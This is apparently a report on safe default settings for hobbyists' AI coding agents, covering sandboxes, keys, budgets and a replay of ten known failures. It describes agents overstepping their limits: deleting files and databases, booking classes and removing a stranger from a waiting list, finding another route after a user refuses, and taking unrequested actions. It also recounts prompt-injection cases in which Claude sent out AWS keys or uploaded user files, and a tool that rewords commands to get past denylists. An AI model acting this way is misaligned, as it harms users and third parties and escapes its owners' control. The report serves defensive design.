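A token budget can stop an agent just before it finishes something useful. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents batches of 2.6 to 5.6 million items to process, with a limit of 5 million tokens and ten hours. In one task, the agent had to judge whether AI had written each document. Sending every document to a large model would have far exceeded the token budget, so the agent had to build something that used fewer tokens, such as a short program or a small trained model.

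Ten models attempted three tasks twice each, for 60 runs. Twenty-one runs ended because they used up their token budget, eight of them before the agent had delivered its answer. The agents could check their remaining budget at any time, and their instructions warned them about the cutoff. In one run, GPT 5.6 Sol wrote that it needed to watch the budget, then started a script that labelled thousands of samples through the paid API, and the budget ran out soon afterwards.

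Sonthalia and colleagues then repeated all 21 runs without enforcing the budget. The table shows the average scores before and after they replaced the interrupted runs. The last column compares the new score with the same model's score when it answered a sample of items one at a time.

| Model and task | Budget enforced | Overruns allowed | Share of one-at-a-time score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, detecting AI-written text | 0.713 | 0.929 | Over 100% |
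| GPT 5.6 Sol, detecting AI-written text | 0.500 | 0.800 | About 86% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, extracting product details | 0.184 | 0.386 | 90% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, matching products to searches | 0.198 | 0.272 | About 49% |

Opus 5 had been close to a very good solution, but more tokens barely improved GPT 5.6 Sol's product matching. Of all 60 runs, 48 had fallen clearly short of the model's one-at-a-time score, and allowing overruns only reduced that to 47. Some agents failed without using up their budget. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite once read the first 49 lines of a file, treated them as the whole batch, and finished with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

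The experiment probably overstates how much the budget lowered scores. Sonthalia and colleagues reran only the interrupted runs, some of which had scored badly because their answers were missing, so a second attempt might well have improved the average even with the same budget. The budget was also deliberately tight for the amount of data, so these results don't show how often a reasonable limit would interrupt ordinary work.

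For a hobbyist, the results suggest that a budget that pauses the job is better than one that ends it. The Opus 5 runs on AI-written text cost about $29 each on average, and an owner who could inspect the unfinished work might be willing to pay more. An agent can also reduce the loss if the job is stopped by saving a rough but complete answer early and improving it later.

### Databases and storage that became private by default

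MongoDB, a popular database program, once accepted connections from any address without a password by default. A user reported the problem in February 2012, but the setting took more than two years to change, according to *It's the Data, Stupid!* by Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Shodan counted nearly 30,000 open MongoDB databases in July 2015. The official Linux packages accepted only connections from the same computer by default from version 2.6, and every download did from version 3.6.

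The number of open databases rose at first, reaching at least 35,000 by December 2015, according to Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!*. The most common version among them was 3.0.7, which was newer than the safer packages. Shodan concluded that many people were changing the default, and suggested that others had upgraded but kept their old configuration files.

The longer trend is more encouraging. Morag (2026), in *MongoDB Ransom Isn’t Back*, found about 3,100 completely open servers among more than 200,000 that Shodan could detect. That is 91% fewer than in December 2015, but the default isn't the only cause. Criminals have wiped open databases and demanded ransom for years, which gave owners a strong reason to close them, and 1,416 of the 3,100 open servers had already lost their data this way. Morag also found 763 ready-made container images that set MongoDB to accept connections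 from any address without a password. Anyone who uses such an image and opens its port to the internet loses the protection of the default.

The results for cloud storage are more mixed. Microsoft began blocking public access on new Azure storage accounts in November 2023. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found that the share of Azure storage containers open to the public fell from 5% to 2.6% in a year, and Datadog considered the new default a likely reason. AWS had made a similar change in April 2023. The share of its storage buckets that block public access rose from 73% to 79%, but the share open to the public only fell from 1.5% to 1.48%.

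AWS buckets had always been private unless their owners opened them. The new default that AWS (2022) announced did not affect existing buckets, so it could prevent some future mistakes but not close a bucket that was already public. Some owners also want public buckets, for example to host images for a website.

Users keep unsafe defaults too. Microsoft enables long-lived keys by default on certain Azure AI resources, and Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 97% of Azure organisations leave them enabled.

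These examples probably understate the temptation to disable an agent's sandbox. Keeping a database private may inconvenience its owner once, during set-up, while a sandbox that doesn't suit the work can interrupt someone many times a day. But the examples show why a new default may not reach the people who most need it. When Anthropic switched to auto mode, for example, anyone who had already chosen bypass mode could stay in it.

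### The case for few interruptions and the case for confinement

In October 2025, Willison wrote that Claude Code's default mode required constant attention, while bypass mode let him do something else as the agent solved difficult problems. He described three projects he had finished that way in 48 hours. For someone with one free evening a week, having to approve every step could mean a project never gets finished. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck about an agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three pull requests ready in the morning.

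Building a separate environment also takes time. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Agentics* argues that people want agents to be autonomous, easy to set up and secure, but can have only two of the three. In its example, an isolated service for running Claude Code in the background takes a month to build. The argument is weaker when the agent comes with a sandbox, because the user doesn't have to build one.

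In March 2026, Willison still wanted coding agents to run in a robust sandbox by default, and he didn't trust AI-based protection against prompt injection. This fits his enthusiasm for unattended work, since a sandbox limits what can go wrong while nobody is watching.

An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 is a strong argument for confinement. A researcher persuaded an employee to paste a routine-looking prompt into Claude Code. One step was to read the employee's AWS keys and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the request came from the user, a check that compares the agent's actions with the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Blocking access to either the key file or the outside address would have prevented the theft.

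Security researchers also object to the choices current products offer. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research and commercial agents, finds that the only alternative to frequent prompts is often an automatic reviewer that users can barely control. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that every current method of reducing prompts requires either more trust in the agent or a correctly configured sandbox.

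### Freedom inside the boundary, questions at its edge

The design that best satisfies both sides lets an agent work freely inside a boundary and asks the user only when the agent needs something outside it. Codex works this way by default. So does the agent in the code editor Zed, which can't write outside the project, change the `.git` folder or make network requests without an exception. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* says the company chose a sandbox over very detailed lists of permitted commands because the sandbox reduced interruptions without weakening security.

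Users also need a way to make narrow exceptions. If the only way to install one package is to turn off the sandbox, many people will turn it off and forget to turn it back on. Letting one command reach one site solves the problem while keeping the sandbox on.

The design works badly when ordinary work often runs into the sandbox's limits. In May 2026, users on the Cursor forum reported that the sandbox broke website look-ups, file searches and the standard Mac shell. A few forum posts don't show how common these faults were, but a user who hits one every hour has a good reason to disable the sandbox. A maker that wants users to leave the sandbox on has to fix such faults quickly.

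A request to cross the sandbox's boundary is still an approval prompt, and a tired user may accept it. For Claude Cowork, whose users often can't read shell commands, Anthropic first put the whole agent in a virtual machine, with no outside process that could grant an exception. This was stricter but less reliable, because the agent couldn't respond if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent's loop outside the virtual machine but kept the code the agent runs inside it.

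*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that when a user refuses a request, agents look for another way to complete the task. This is useful if the user objected only to the method, but if the user objected to the action itself, the agent may find a permitted way to do it anyway.

Even a boundary that works as designed can let data out. In one attack on Claude Cowork, a malicious file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's Anthropic API key. Claude used that key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The network rules permitted the upload because Cowork has to reach Anthropic's servers. Anthropic fixed this by rejecting requests that used any key other than the session's own.

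The sandbox may also be off without the user knowing. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that some agent sandboxes fail silently inside containers, leaving commands unprotected. Claude Code's default settings also leave commands unprotected when its sandbox can't start. The agent keeps working normally, so the user has no reason to check.

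## Which defaults would have contained the known failures?

Together, keeping live keys out of the agent's reach and letting it write only to a copy of one project would probably have stopped seven of the ten failures replayed below. A backup that the agent can't delete and a hard cap on spending would have made eight of the ten much less damaging, but would not have stopped any of them.

### Settings for three situations

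An agent running overnight has nobody at the keyboard, unlike one in an afternoon trial. An agent working on a live service can harm people other than the user, even when someone is watching.

| | Trying a tool for an afternoon | Running overnight | Touching a live service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writable folders | A fresh copy of one project | A fresh copy, in a sandbox with its own kernel | A fresh copy, for drafts and scripts |
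| Network for commands | Package registry during set-up, then off | Off once set-up ends | Only the address of that service |
| Credentials | A key for the model, with its own budget | The same | Add a read-only key for one resource |
| Approval | A classifier inside the copy, the user for anything outside it | Refuse anything outside the copy | The user runs every change |
| Steps and time | 75 steps or 40 minutes a run | The same for each task, and 750 steps or six hours in total | 30 steps or 15 minutes |
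| Money | $5 a run, $20 prepaid | $5 a task, $45 prepaid | $2, and no permission to create paid resources |
| Backup | Push the original first | Push the original first | A backup in another account, restored once as a test |

For a live database, the agent can write the change without ever holding a password that allows writing. It first tries the change on a restored backup, and the user notes how many rows it affected. The user then runs the same change on the real database inside a transaction, which holds the result until someone confirms it:

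```
BEGIN;
UPDATE orders SET status = 'shipped' WHERE batch = 118;
```

If the rehearsal changed 40 rows and the database now reports 40, the user types `COMMIT`. If it reports 4,000, the user types `ROLLBACK` to undo the change. Many web services have no equivalent commands, so the agent may need a key with write access. The user should limit that key to one operation if the service allows it, and revoke it after the run.

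### How the limits follow from the task

The limits are based on what a successful run normally uses. This table uses the prices and step sizes from the earlier cost example, with caching, 1,000 tokens of output per step and 30 seconds per step.

| Job | Typical successful run | Multiplied by | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small task in the afternoon | 25 steps, 12.5 minutes, $1.44 | 3 | 75 steps, 40 minutes, $5 |
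| Twenty small tasks overnight | 500 steps, 4 hours 10 minutes, $28.80 | 1.5 | 750 steps, 6 hours, $45 |
| One rehearsed change to a live service | 10 steps, 5 minutes, $0.52 | 3 | 30 steps, 15 minutes, $2 |

These costs are assumptions. After five successful runs, a user can replace them with the middle value of their own.

The factor of three is also a judgement. It lets an agent make a mistake and recover, while limiting the cost of the worst afternoon run to the price of a sandwich. If useful runs keep hitting the limit, the factor is too low.

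In the afternoon example, the run usually reaches its spending limit before its step limit. Tripling the number of steps more than quadruples the cost, so a $5 limit ends the run at about step 65. The step limit matters more with a cheap model.

The overnight total can be tighter because twenty tasks are unlikely to overrun together. Each task gets a new session and one attempt. If a missing package makes every task fail slowly, nine of them will use up the $45 and the run will end early, which is better than paying for all twenty.

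Some tools can't limit the cost of a single run. The prepaid balance is then the real cap, provided automatic top-up is off. Ten typical afternoon runs would cost $14.40, so $20 is enough. People on a subscription should turn off extra usage and rely on the limits for steps and time. On Linux, this adds a time limit to any agent that starts from a script:

```
timeout 40m ./run-agent.sh
```

It normally stops the programs that the script started too, but it can't switch off a server the agent has rented.

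### Replaying ten failures

The entries below are judgements about what would have happened with different defaults. Nine of the ten failures were described earlier in this report. The tenth is from August 2026, when an AI assistant booked gym classes in Australia beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The user hadn't approved this, and the assistant couldn't reverse it.

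| Failure | Would probably have stopped it | Would have limited the loss | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS volume | No live key within reach | Backup in another account | Limits on steps, time and money |
| Hobbyist's Supabase database | A password for a test database only | Backup in another account | Writable folders, money limit |
| 48,218 project files | One writable copy | A pushed copy of the project | Network, credentials, money limit |
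| Mac home folder | One writable copy | Backup | Network, credentials, money limit |
| Family photographs | Working on a copy of the desktop | Backup | Network, credentials, money limit |
| DN42 servers | A key that can't create large servers | AWS's hard cap, which didn't exist yet | Writable folders, backup |
| $453 Codex job | A copy of the project without its `.env` file | Prepaid credit without top-up | A limit on tool calls, backup |
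| Stolen Bedrock keys | None for certain | Temporary keys for one cheap model | Sandbox, approvals, step limits |
| Two agents in an 11-day loop | A limit on turns that covers their exchange | Hard cap | Writable folders, backup |
| Gym waiting list | The user's approval of each change | None | Sandbox, money limit, backup |

The table probably overstates how well the defaults work, since nine of these failures influenced their design. The gym booking is the only one that did not. Just one default would have stopped it, and only if the user had noticed that the booking also affected a stranger.

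Some entries depend on people keeping to the default. The hobbyist deliberately gave the agent the live database and might have done so whatever the tool recommended. The photographs are a similar case, because someone who wants a tidy desktop may not think to copy it first. In the 48,218-file case, the developer couldn't use Claude Code's own sandbox because they were on Windows.

### Which defaults to set first

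This ranking gives the most weight to the failures a default would have stopped, then to the losses it would have limited, and then to how little it gets in the way. The times are estimates for someone setting up a default for the first time.

| Rank | Default | Stopped | Limited | Effort | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No live keys within reach | 4 | 1 | 10 to 60 minutes per service | Tests that need real data |
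| 2 | One writable copy | 3 | 0 | 10 minutes | Work across several projects |
| 3 | A backup the agent can't delete | 0 | 5 | An hour or two | Nothing |
| 4 | Hard cap or prepaid credit | 0 | 3 | 5 minutes | Expensive runs |
| 5 | Limits on steps and time | 1 | 0 | 5 minutes | Long runs |
| 6 | The user approves irreversible actions | 1 | 0 | 15 minutes | Unattended changes to live services |
| 7 | No network after set-up | 0 | 0 | Minutes to hours | Live research and installing packages mid-run |

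Someone with only 20 minutes would do better with a different order: buying prepaid credit, turning off automatic top-up, and giving the agent a fresh copy of the project, which often doesn't include the project's keys.

The network rule comes last partly because the table credits narrower defaults for failures they could have stopped, including the PocketOS deletion and the Codex job. Blocking the connection would also have stopped both, but it would have kept the agents from using the network for their work. The rule also ranks low because none of the ten failures involved prompt injection. It belongs near the top for anyone whose agent reads web pages or strangers' bug reports, which can contain injected instructions.

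### An experiment these defaults would block

Suppose a hobbyist wants an agent to test charting libraries overnight for a small web app. The agent should install each library, draw the same graph, measure how long that takes and use the results to choose what to try next. It can't know in advance which packages it will need, so the overnight settings would stop it at the second library.

The user can relax one setting for one night:

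1. Create a new sandbox from a fresh copy of the app, with sample data and no keys inside. The model's key stays with a proxy on the host.
2. Allow that sandbox, and no other, to reach `registry.npmjs.org`.
3. Start the run with the usual six-hour and $45 limits.
4. In the morning, save the results and delete the sandbox.

A malicious package could still run during the night. It could read the app's source code and some invented numbers, and the registry is the only outside site it could reach directly. If the source code is secret, the experiment should use a blank test app instead. Deleting the sandbox also closes the connection, so the user doesn't have to remember to do it. Before adding the winning library to the real app, the user should check its publisher and history.

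Turning off the whole sandbox would have been faster, but it would have exposed every file in the home folder to whatever the agent installed.

### Why nobody knows how well the layers combine

The proposal stacks several protections, and there is little evidence on how they work together. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 and sorts them into 17 categories. Five papers propose or evaluate ways to isolate an agent, and six propose ways to control its permissions. None of the 11 tests its method against the other kind on a shared benchmark, so a developer can't look up whether a sandbox or narrow permissions would stop more attacks, or how much using both would help.

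Multiplying the miss rates of two safeguards gives their combined miss rate only if their failures are independent. If a sandbox misses 10% of harmful actions and a classifier misses 11%, the two together would miss about 1% if their failures were independent, but could miss as many as 10% if the same actions get past both.

In Anthropic's August study of approval prompts, testers refused 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the classifier also blocked, but only six of the 116 (about 5%) that it missed. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too, so adding a person helped less than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the 5% figure rests on only six refusals.

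Layers that check different things should overlap less. A classifier judges what a command appears to do, a sandbox checks where it writes, and a backup in another account works whatever went wrong. This is a good reason to combine them, but it is inferred from their design, and nobody has measured the overlap.

Rashidi also complains that researchers don't retest their defences against known failures. The main example is ShellSieve, a program that looks for ways round denylists, which name forbidden commands and allow everything else. ShellSieve uses a model to reword a forbidden command, then runs the result in a sandbox to see whether it works. Of 1,709 denylists from GitHub, 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of rewording.

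Vaughan (2026), in *Balkanised Execution Security*, applies the review to Codex and warns that there is no evidence its sandbox stops these reworded commands. The worry seems overstated for deletions outside the project, because the operating system checks which file a program tries to delete, however the `rm` command is spelled. Reworded commands do weaken any plan that relies on deny rules, including the rule against `terraform destroy` suggested earlier.

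The review also notes that researchers who study permissions assume the rules are written correctly, but hobbyists will often get them wrong. In one benchmark it describes, Claude Code took unrequested actions in 17.1% of cases when the prompt didn't state what it was authorised to do, and in none when the prompt did. Permission systems don't address this, because the agent may be allowed to do everything it did. A user can state the scope in one sentence of the request, although a result from purpose-built scenarios may not carry over to everyday work.

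Rashidi infers these gaps mainly from missing citations and missing shared tests, and acknowledges that the search may have missed relevant work. Eight of the 17 categories contain a single paper. The central complaint still looks fair, since even the July prompt injection tests only compared Codex with both its sandbox and reviewer on to Codex with neither, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed.

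Users can at least check their own combination. Before a long run, they can ask the agent to try three things that should fail:

```
touch ~/probe
curl https://example.com
cat ~/.aws/credentials
```

In a container, the first command will succeed, but the file should not appear in the laptop's home folder. These checks take a minute and catch wrong settings, but they don't test whether a hostile program could break out. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in May 2026, researchers demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor under rules that excluded attacks requiring an unsafe mode. Two earlier flaws in Claude Code, both since fixed, could let a malicious project run code or steal API keys before the user agreed to trust it. Anyone opening a stranger's project should update the agent first and run the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine.

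### How the proposal compares with official guidance

Published guidance supports most of these defaults but gives few numbers. The fullest government document is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends the minimum access for each task, credentials that expire when the task ends, and systems that stop and ask a person when unsure. It also recommends ways to interrupt long-running tasks but suggests no limit on steps, time or money.

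The agencies are stricter about which jobs to give an agent, advising only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out much of the live-service column. Their guidance is for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, where a mistake can affect far more people than one in a side project with a few dozen users. But it is probably still right for a hobbyist whose database holds other people's addresses or payments.

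The agencies also want a person to approve high-impact actions, such as network egress. The proposal instead controls egress with a fixed rule, to avoid approval fatigue. It is consistent with the agencies' view that the designer or operator, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. A rule that always requires approval before a deployment meets this requirement, but a classifier on its own does not, because it leaves the decision to a model.

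The UK's National Cyber Security Centre went further on isolation in interim advice published on 20 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* says formal guidance will eventually replace it. According to DIGIT, the advice says agents should always run in a sandbox, and that the most robust choice for particularly risky work is a disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded beforehand. The overnight settings follow the same approach. *Agentic Coding*, from HMCTS, the courts service for England and Wales, already requires its developers to run coding agents in a dev container.

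CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the centre also wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug". At home, closing the terminal isn't enough, because rented servers keep running. The user should keep a short note somewhere other than the agent's machine, with links to the pages for revoking each key and deleting rented servers.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, offers the guidance closest to the hobbyist's situation. Its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* recommends running the agent in a sandbox, blocking access to credential stores, using temporary keys and disabling the network unless the task needs it. It also recommends limits on processor use, memory, disk space and the number of processes, but not on spending. Its suggestion to keep secrets in environment variables is poor advice for a key the agent shouldn't have, because the commands an agent runs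 can usually read those variables.

For spending, the closest match comes from AWS, which sells cloud services. AWS describes budgets for each cycle, task and day, with automatic cutoffs, as a mark of a well-run agent system, and advises enforcing cost controls outside the agent's own loop.

NIST, the US standards agency, is still adapting its general catalogue of security controls for single agents and groups of agents, so it has no finished rules to compare. Vaughan (2026), in *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative*, wrote in June that publication was expected between late 2026 and 2027.

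### What users can't fix themselves

A careful user can set up nearly everything in the proposal, but several settings only work around a weakness in someone else's product.

| Weakness | What the user can do | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox is off when the agent first starts | Turn it on and require it | The agent's maker |
| A single run has no cost limit | Load a small prepaid balance | The agent's maker or the model provider |
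| An approval prompt shows a command but not what it will affect | Run a preview on a copy | The agent's maker |
| A key can do far more than its owner needs | Keep it away from the agent | The service that issues it |
| A deletion through the API takes effect at once | Keep a backup in another account | The hosting company |
| Billing data arrives up to a day late | Block large purchases in advance | The cloud provider |

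Some of these repairs are fairly ordinary engineering, such as the delay Railway added to API deletions after the PocketOS loss. AWS service quotas limit how many resources an account can use. Kelly of Waxell points out that they can block a request immediately, as AWS account policies do. A low quota on new personal accounts would protect people who have never heard of quotas or account policies.

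Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw and the three similar assistants all put trusted instructions and untrusted text into the same model context. No setting separates the two, so the owner can only limit what the assistant can read, change and send.

Agent makers could help most by having their agents turn on a sandbox at first launch and refuse to run commands if it fails to start. Codex already turns on a sandbox by default. If Anthropic and Google did the same, users who never opened their agent's settings would be protected against the kind of command that emptied a Mac's home folder. Users who needed wider access could still grant it one folder or site at a time.
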